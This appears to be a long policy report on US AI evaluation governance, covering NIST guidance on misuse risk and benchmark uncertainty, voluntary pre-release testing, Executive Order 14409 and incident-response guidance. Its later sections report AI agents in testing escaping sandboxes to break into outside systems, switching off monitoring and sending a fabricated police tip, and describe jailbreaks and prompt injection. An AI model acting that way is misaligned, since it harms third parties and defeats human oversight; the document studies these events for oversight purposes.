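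The argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model deprives legitimate users of its benefits, which achieves little if attackers can do just as well without it. But marginal risk depends on the baseline, and NIST recommends including existing AI models in it. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points over the last. Every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, although the attacker's chance has risen from 1% to 3%. The same problem arises when companies relax their safety frameworks because their competitors have done so.

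One remedy is to report a second figure against a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without AI. Legislators mostly need this figure, because it is better for judging how dangerous models in general have become. The moving baseline is better for deciding whether holding back a particular model would help. A company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the only models that belong permanently in that baseline are those whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, which the company cannot recall.

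### Public comment and the second draft

NIST usually invites public comment on a draft by a set deadline, revises the text, and then may issue a final document or ask for another round of comments. People could comment on AI 800-1 by email or through a government website, and copies of the comments can be requested under freedom of information law. An American agency making a binding rule generally has to respond to serious objections, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency does not. NIST has no such duty with voluntary guidance, so commenters have to rely on persuasion.

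More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST did not specify in this announcement who asked for what, but its changes suggest that many readers found the draft too general. It added an appendix on measuring misuse risk, another on chemical and biological risks, and a third on cyberattacks. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk throughout.

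NIST said that it had also revised the guidelines to apply proportionately to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that it supported the trustworthy development of both open and closed models. The third objective now has "if necessary" in its title, perhaps because advice to guard the weights makes no sense for developers who publish them. These developers also have an interest in marginal risk, since they can argue that similar models are already in circulation.

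NIST also added advice for other companies in the supply chain, including cloud providers, websites that host models, app stores and outside evaluators. This makes sense because the original developer of an open model cannot monitor everyone who runs it, but a hosting site can at least act on reports of misuse.

The second comment period ended on 15 March 2025, and AI 800-1 probably never became final. The draft was based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January, five days after NIST published the draft. The institute's mandate changed that June, and the later documents in the series are about measurement.

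Companies and their customers can still give force to an unfinished draft, and other governments can build on it. Lawyers expect NIST's drafts to matter to companies even before they are final. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, which covers a different NIST draft, advised companies to comment and press for flexibility because the final version might end up in procurement rules and commercial contracts. This had already happened with SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which government contractors have to implement. But an abandoned draft is weak evidence of the standard of care, because a company can reply that the government never adopted it.

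### Running a benchmark properly

Much of NIST's later guidance concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. On 30 January 2026 CAISI published the first draft of NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks that a computer runs and scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. This matters because organisations increasingly use benchmark results to decide which AI systems to buy and deploy, especially when they are short of time or money (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*).

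Small differences in method can change a score enormously. Imagine a model that has a 40% chance of solving each question on any one attempt. If the tester allows one attempt, it scores about 40%. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts the question as solved when any of them is right, the expected score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 92\%.$$

Both figures accurately describe the same model, but anyone who compared them without knowing the method would think they described two very different models.

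AI 800-2 covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It advises testers to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the answer. NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with stable answers that a computer can check, and less suitable for subjective questions or work in which people and models interact. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the guidance appears to still be a draft.

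The international network of safety bodies used that draft for its own guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, is for outside evaluators, many of them new to the work, who run existing tests on language models. It takes them through the process in order:

1. Decide why they are testing and define the capability they want to measure.
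2. Survey the available benchmarks, read some of the questions and check that the difficulty is right. If every strong model scores 98%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.
3. Consider whether the model has already seen the questions in training, which can inflate its score. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk.
4. Choose the instructions, settings and scoring rules, and record every later change and its effect.
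5. Experiment to find out what the model can do at its best, then run the test and look for errors in the code.

Testers often use another AI model to grade long answers. The network recommends comparing a representative sample of the model's grades with human judgements. It also warns that automation may lead testers to measure what a computer can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. For example, a computer can check whether an answer names the right chemical much more easily than whether its explanation would help a beginner.

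The network says that testers comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but may sometimes give each model different instructions. If testers want to find out what two models can do, and they give both the same instructions when these suit only one, they will underestimate the other. The network leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less computing power still counts as good practice, which will matter a lot to small evaluators.

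### What a score of 60% means

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, deals with the uncertainty in a score. Jamison (2026) reported in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that common practice often rests on unstated assumptions and mixes up different measures of performance. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

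Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, and running the test again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 questions of the same kind might include 55 or 66 that it can solve. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

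$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%.

A law might restrict any model that can answer at least 65% of such questions. The best estimate for this model is below that threshold, but 65% is well inside the interval. If the model's real accuracy were exactly 65%, it would still score 60% or lower on about one test in six. A regulator could therefore easily be wrong to clear the model, but if it restricted the model, it would have to explain why, given a score below the threshold. With the same 60% score, the test would need about 370 questions for the interval to exclude 65%.

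Running the same 100 questions again would not help. With $k$ runs of $n$ questions, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{k}\right)}$$

where $V$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and $W$ how much its answers to the same question vary from run to run. More runs reduce only the second part. In the example, $W$ is zero because the model always gives the same result, so a thousand runs leave the error at 4.9 points. If the model instead had a 60% chance on every question, $V$ would be zero and ten runs would reduce the error to about 1.5 points. NIST therefore suggests running each question several times, which helps with most models because their answers do vary.

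NIST also describes a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance $p$ that a model solves a question depends on the model's ability $a$ and the question's difficulty $d$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

Testers who estimate the difficulty of each question along with the abilities of the models can get narrower intervals and see which questions are unusually hard. This requires extra assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies across questions. If these are wrong, the narrower intervals may be misleading.

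Legislators could avoid the uncertainty by setting the threshold at 65% on these 100 questions. The model would then clearly be below it, but the law would regulate scores on a list of questions instead of the danger itself. A developer could train its model to fail those questions and leave the underlying ability intact.

A better law would specify how to treat uncertainty in a test result. It could restrict a model if any part of its interval is above 65%, which would cover the model in the example, or only if the whole interval is above 65%, which would not. The first rule gives a company that wants to avoid restrictions a reason to pay for a longer, more precise test. Under the second, the company benefits from a short, imprecise test, because a wide interval is unlikely to lie entirely above 65%. The first rule seems better for weapons tests, since the company controls how carefully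 it tests.

Larger tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions written in partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. The same calculation would give an interval of about 63% to 71% for that score, so this test could not establish whether the best model was above the imaginary 65% threshold either.

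### Measuring how much a model helps a person

A benchmark tests what a model can answer, but the danger depends partly on what a person can do with the answers. A beginner may ask the wrong questions, miss a mistake in the reply or fail at the lab work. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model improves a person's performance. To measure it, they can randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model, then compare how many in each group finish a task. The difference is a direct estimate of how much the model raises the chance of success, which is one part of its marginal risk.

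CAISSI published NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) on 24 November 2026, and NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. Shared practices would be useful partly because organisations define "uplift" differently. Some use it for any improvement in human performance, and others only for help with harmful tasks.

Getting a large enough sample is harder, because volunteers are much more expensive than benchmark questions. Suppose there are 40 people in each group, and six (15%) finish the task with the internet alone while twelve (30%) finish with the model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference, even though the observed success rate doubled. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 15 points, the researchers would need about 120 people in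 each group. The company might release a newer model before they had recruited that many people and analysed the results.

Researchers also cannot let volunteers make a real nerve agent, so they have to use a safer task and then argue about how well success at it predicts success at the dangerous one. In AI 800-1, NIST warned that imitating an attacker realistically might be too dangerous or unethical, and that organisations might lack the expertise and equipment to do it.

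Scale hopes DualChem will give some indication of uplift for beginners without a trial involving people. DualChem uses realistic chemistry questions that could serve a good or bad purpose, whereas older benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. The researchers found that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but they cannot replace a study with people, because the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can act on the answers.

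### What a regulator can do with the guidance

Guidance on measurement would help a regulator most by making companies' results comparable. If two companies define a capability in the same way, allow the same number of attempts and report uncertainty intervals, officials can see whether a difference in scores is likely to be real. If the companies also describe their methods in enough detail, the regulator can repeat a test or hire someone to do it. A law could require all this without naming a particular benchmark, which might be out of date within a year. The European code of practice already does part of this by requiring evaluations to be reproducible and valid, including under real-world conditions, as the network points out. The network's own guidance can help a company work out how to meet that requirement.

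Even with good methods for measuring risk, regulators have to judge for themselves how much to accept. Two officials may agree that a model raises a beginner's chance of making a toxin by 5 percentage points and still disagree about whether the company should release it, because they weigh the possible deaths against the model's benefits differently.

The guidance is also weakest on the topics regulators probably need most. The network's document leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, uplift studies and most questions about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. NIST has addressed some of these topics elsewhere, but a regulator that relied only on automated benchmarks would know much more about which questions a model can answer than about what it might do or help someone do.

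Companies benefit from a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, whereas on most benchmarks they want a high one. A company that puts little effort into testing its model, with poor instructions and few attempts, will get the low score it prefers. NIST's advice to try as hard as possible to draw out the model's capabilities is sound, but it is voluntary, and a reader cannot easily tell from a low score how hard the testers tried. The regulator therefore needs either access to the model or an evaluator whom the company cannot influence.

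### Whether developers have changed their testing

It is hard to tell whether these documents have changed what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the July 2024 first draft of AI 800-1, so a company that follows the draft today may just be doing what it did before. A better test would be whether companies adopted practices that were rare before the guidance, such as reporting a confidence interval for generalized accuracy, and cited NIST as the reason.

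A 2026 report for NIST sketches how to evaluate whether AI standards achieve goals such as promoting innovation, reducing harm and earning public trust. Its author argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* that asking for standards will produce plenty of them, but that people are more likely to adopt those that meet a practical need. By that reasoning, developers are more likely to adopt AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 than AI 800-1. They already run benchmarks, and calculating an interval takes almost no extra work, while following AI 800-1 could mean delaying a profitable model.

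Developers would also find the guidance easier to apply if they could see how the government's own testers use it, but officials have made this harder. In June 2026 they told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was \$10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI still writes guidance, and the uplift draft came out about two weeks after the Associated Press report, but companies now have fewer official examples of good tests.

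## Government testing of models before release

NIST's drafts on testing are public. Government safety bodies also advise individual developers privately, by testing a model before its release and reporting what they found. The developer then decides whether to change anything.

For example, a company might send its next model to a safety body six weeks before launch, in two versions: one with the safeguards that customers will get, and one with none. Specialists use the unprotected version to measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's software. They attack the protected version to see whether a criminal could get the same help. If an attack works, the specialists send the company the exact wording, its engineers train a filter against it, and the specialists try again.

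A private report to a developer can include details that public guidance has to leave out, such as a working attack. These details make the report more useful to that developer, but others with the same weakness learn nothing from it unless someone turns the finding into general advice. Customers and legislators also can't check whether the developer acted on the report.

### The testing agreements

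The US AI Safety Institute made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Both were memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do, usually without legally enforceable obligations.

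In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total may include tests of models already released, because the agreements cover those too.

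Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other parts of government could join the tests, and the agreements allowed work in classified settings. CAISI wrote that the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", which suggests a company could ignore a finding without breaking its agreement.

UK AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations with both bodies grew into a partnership in which their staff could test the company's systems at various stages of development. Whittaker's law-firm summary, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that developers had given the testers deep access to their systems. Early access probably matters more than the number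 of tests. A company that learns of a weakness months before launch can redesign a safeguard, but in the last week it may only have time to block the particular attack the testers used.

### What developers changed

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their work with British and American government testers. According to the AI Security Institute, the accounts describe how the testers and companies worked together to find and fix vulnerabilities. The testers looked for ways around the models' safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards.

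Another change came from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. They worked on a classifier that automatically identifies dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company then used it on conversations with Claude, and that early data suggested it performed well. The NNSA is not an AI safety body, but the project shows how private advice can spread, because Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

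These accounts are good evidence that testing can lead to changes in products, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because they come from companies and testers who both benefit from reporting success. An annual count of the weaknesses reported, fixed and left unfixed would give outsiders much more information, and need not reveal any attack.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. The White House had been considering pre-release testing since at least that spring, and an early draft order would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In late May the White House abruptly postponed a draft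 nearly identical to the final text, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The testing process has five steps:

1. Federal agencies create a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
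2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
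4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners. They get the model early so that, for example, a bank or an electricity company can find and repair flaws in its own systems.
5. The developer releases the model. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

Earlier drafts of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* called the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version, and described it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not to the public. If the partners then have the model for a month before its public release, the government could see it as much as two months before the public does.

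The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreement with the developer.

The order also moved authority away from CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, lead the work. The National Law Review pointed out that NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role, even though it has traditionally been responsible for AI benchmarks and standards. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times. One argument for involving the NSA is that it knows more about cyberattacks than a standards agency, but an intelligence agency is also less likely to publish what it learns.

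### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework for steps two to four. A White House official said they met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the White House planned to share the details only with companies in the process, not publish them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

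It is therefore hard to tell who has joined, and there appears to be no public list of participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a briefing on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), but attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. It was unclear in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

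The government has good reason to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on the answers, and criminals could learn which attacks officials worry about most. That argument applies much less to the rules for taking part. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and companies could learn how the government will protect their secrets, or how it will select partners, without seeing any test questions.

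The secrecy also has drawbacks. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to take part. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this, and that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any result. Cato usually opposes regulation, so its complaint suggests that the dispute is not simply between supporters and opponents of regulation.

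### When a developer does not fix a problem

Ignoring a warning from CAISI or UK AISI has almost no consequences for a company under the testing agreements. Neither body can delay a release or fine anyone. They can repeat the warning, tell other parts of government, or publish their results if the agreement and their superiors allow it. Other agencies have power over companies, and the US Commerce Department used it against Anthropic in June 2026.

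Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Government officials learned of this and contacted the company.

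The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls said that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said that officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

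By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the earlier safeguards, even though another part of the same department had restricted the model because of them.

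Anthropic also argued that the technique added almost no danger. In its tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. An administration official claimed instead that the technique had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. The two claims cannot both be right. An independent published test could have settled the question, but CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments.

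The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, called it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had no such authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

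Participation in the process set up by Executive Order 14409 was voluntary, but ten days after the president signed the order, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use its newest models. The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this, because it only stops officials from using that part of the order to justify a mandatory licence, and the Commerce Department relied on export law.

OpenAI was more accommodating and, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of approved customers, as noted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It released the model more widely on 9 July. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's model.

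The episode is an imperfect test of what happens when a developer refuses to act, because the weakness, which Amazon found, came to light after the release, and Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything. But it shows that the government can act quickly if it wants to, and that a company has little idea in advance what will trigger a response.

### How a threat changes the decision to share a model

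The possibility of such a response affects whether a company shares its models at all. As a simple illustration, a company submits a model for testing when

$$V + rL > sM$$

- $V$ is the value to the company of expert testing.
- $r$ is how much testing lowers the chance that the government later forces the model off the market, and $L$ is what the company would lose if that happened.
- $s$ is the chance that testing leads to a delay, and $M$ is the cost of the delay.

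Suppose the advice a company gets from government testing is worth \$2 million, but testing carries a 10% chance of a delay that costs \$50 million. The expected cost of testing is \$5 million, so a company that does not fear a forced withdrawal does not submit its model. Now suppose a forced withdrawal would cost \$100 million, and testing lowers its probability from 6% to 2%. This raises the expected benefit of testing from \$2 million to \$6 million, so the company submits its model.

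But if officials start using the test results as grounds for restrictions, the chance of a delay might rise from 10% to 15%. The expected cost is then \$7.5 million, and the company is better off not sharing. So a threat encourages voluntary testing only if companies believe they will be treated better for having submitted a model. Published rules about what officials may do with the results would help persuade them.

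### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary testing can start immediately, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. CAISI signed agreements and completed dozens of evaluations this way. It wrote the agreements flexibly enough to keep up with changes in AI, which is harder to do in a statute.

Cooperation may also produce better tests, because a law could more easily compel a company to provide a model than compel its engineers to be helpful. A willing company can remove safeguards, explain how the model works and fix broken tests quickly. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

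Because the testers cannot block a release, a small, overworked agency cannot hold up the whole industry. White House advisers including David Sacks, a venture capitalist, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment no matter who ran it. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, which represents major software companies, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach".

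### The case against it

The main weakness of voluntary access is that the company sets the terms. It chooses which models to submit, how long testers get and whether they can see a version without safeguards, and it can stop at any time. A developer that expects an embarrassing result has the strongest reason to decline testing. CAISI's more than 40 evaluations are therefore weak evidence about the models it hasn't tested.

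The order also gives officials a lot of discretion over companies that do take part. As Mondaq pointed out, it includes no criteria for selecting trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a security company that can sell what it learns, and to a bank that can repair its systems before its rivals repair theirs. Officials could favour political allies, or make things difficult for a developer they dislike. Juan Londoño, an analyst at Cato, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

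He had some reason to worry. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued. Outsiders have no good way to rule out that officials imposed the June export controls in retaliation, because the government published neither its threshold nor its reasons. But the dispute doesn't prove retaliation, since Amazon's researchers had found a way around a safeguard.

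The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together create a barrier in practice that companies cannot evaluate or challenge. This seems right for a company that fears the consequences of declining, and the order explicitly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company can still sue under other laws, as Anthropic's customer did, but its model may no longer be competitive by the time the lawsuit ends.

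Two of the largest developers have asked for binding rules. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI tests of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that this reflected business interests as well as genuine concern, because large companies can afford a review more easily than small ones, and the tests might shut Chinese competitors out of the American market. Anthropic said after the Fable 5 episode that regulation should apply equally to all frontier developers.

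A law could take a middle course between voluntary testing and licensing by requiring developers to give the government 30 days to test each model above a published threshold, while leaving the decision to release with the company. Developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to take part, and a slow agency still couldn't hold up a release. A company could ignore the results, but the government would at least know about them.

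Even compulsory tests before release would come too late to prevent some accidents, because a model can cause them while its developer is still deciding whether to release it. Nolan reported that, by early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during safety testing.

### CAISSI's money, leadership and independence

CAISI's budget is \$10 million a year, which is very little for a country with most of the leading developers. UK AISI's is roughly \$80 million. A testing body's budget limits how many specialists it can hire and how many models it can test at once, which matters a lot if several companies plan releases in the same month and each offers 30 days of access.

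The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked the new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the White House's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST has been filling in since.

By November the White House had also asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics worried that this could politicise the center's work, and that someone might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, but they gave no examples. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both are possible, but a body that depends on the White House for money and attention will find it harder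 to publish results the White House dislikes.

The halt in published model assessments makes this harder to judge. CAISI continued to test models internally, but customers can no longer read what it found. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August, members of Congress asked why the assessments had stopped appearing. The halt did not cover guidance documents, so companies can still read the government's advice on how to run tests.

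Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves and hire outside evaluators, as the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to do. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge that a private auditor may not have, and they do not depend on the company for future work. This independence is worth much less if the White House can decide what the testers publish.

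## American guidance on incidents during AI training and testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the models included a prototype that OpenAI intended only for internal use, and they exploited many previously unknown software flaws. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

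By October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had described about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The co-founder's own count is probably over 80. About half of the cases reached an outside party. These affected the Australian government's Medicare portal, US State Department forms, several companies the developers did not name, and 15 systems that installed harmful software an agent had published.

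Human mistakes contributed to the incidents. In Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Companies were also slow to notice incidents or to tell the victims. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim told on day 84 would then have six days to save the evidence, and one told after four months may already have lost it.

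On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though some of it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where companies test models.

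| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence; 6. Stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public |

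### Control incidents and near-misses

American law defines a cybersecurity incident mostly by what happens to a computer system or the information on it. The system is the target, and the attacker can be anyone. The agencies wanted a term for events in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, so they defined a "control incident". An event has to meet four conditions:

- One or more AI agents took a significant action.
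- Neither the operator nor an adversary had directed the agent to take it.
- The action compromised a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed that measure to limit the task or to ensure human oversight.

An event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. An agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed test has caused a control incident if the action was significant and uninstructed. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a working password for an outside system, but an engineer happens to end the test before the agent uses it.

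The two kinds of incident overlap, as three short examples show.

| Example | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent in a hacking test leaves its practice network and breaks into a real company. | Yes, with the agent as the source | Yes, with the company as the target |
| An agent sends the police a false tip that nobody asked for. | Yes | Probably not, because it breaks into no system and exposes no data |
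| An outsider hides instructions in a web page. An agent reads them and sends the outsider a customer's files. | No, because the agencies count the action as instructed | Yes |

Hidden instructions of this kind are a prompt injection. The agencies do not treat an action that results from prompt injection, or a model that someone has deliberately backdoored, as the primary cause of a control incident. The word "primary" leaves room for mixed cases. If the misled agent sends the files and then deletes the logs without the outsider telling it to, the deletion could still be a control incident.

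The distinction makes sense because the remedies differ. A prompt injection calls for better defences against outsiders, while an uninstructed break-in suggests that something went wrong in the model's training or in the design of the test. But the distinction is hard to apply at the start of an investigation. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article by an expert at the security company BeyondTrust, who argued that investigators often do not yet know why an agent acted. They have only its credentials, its permissions and a record of its actions. A company should therefore probably report an incident before trying to classify it.

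Whether a model's behavior was "uninstructed" is harder to judge in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. If testers tell a model to attack the machines it finds and say that everything is a simulation, an attack on a real company arguably follows their instructions. But the testers plainly did not intend such an attack, and the agencies' definition includes implicit limits. The agencies also list exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error as an example of a possible control incident. Such a case therefore probably counts, but a company that wanted a shorter list of incidents could argue otherwise.

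The agencies have not been entirely consistent either. The NSA (2026) described control incidents in its 20 October press release as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. This description seems to include the misled agent, since the user did not want to leak any files, but exclude the agent that disables its monitor in a sealed test. The joint document also leaves a common scale of severity to future work. Until the agencies settle these points, two companies with identical records could publish very different totals.

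### Where the practices came from

Work on the guidance began before the incidents. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to add AI to existing doctrine on responding to incidents. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and other groups took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The summer's events probably made the guidance more urgent and gave the agencies real cases to think about.

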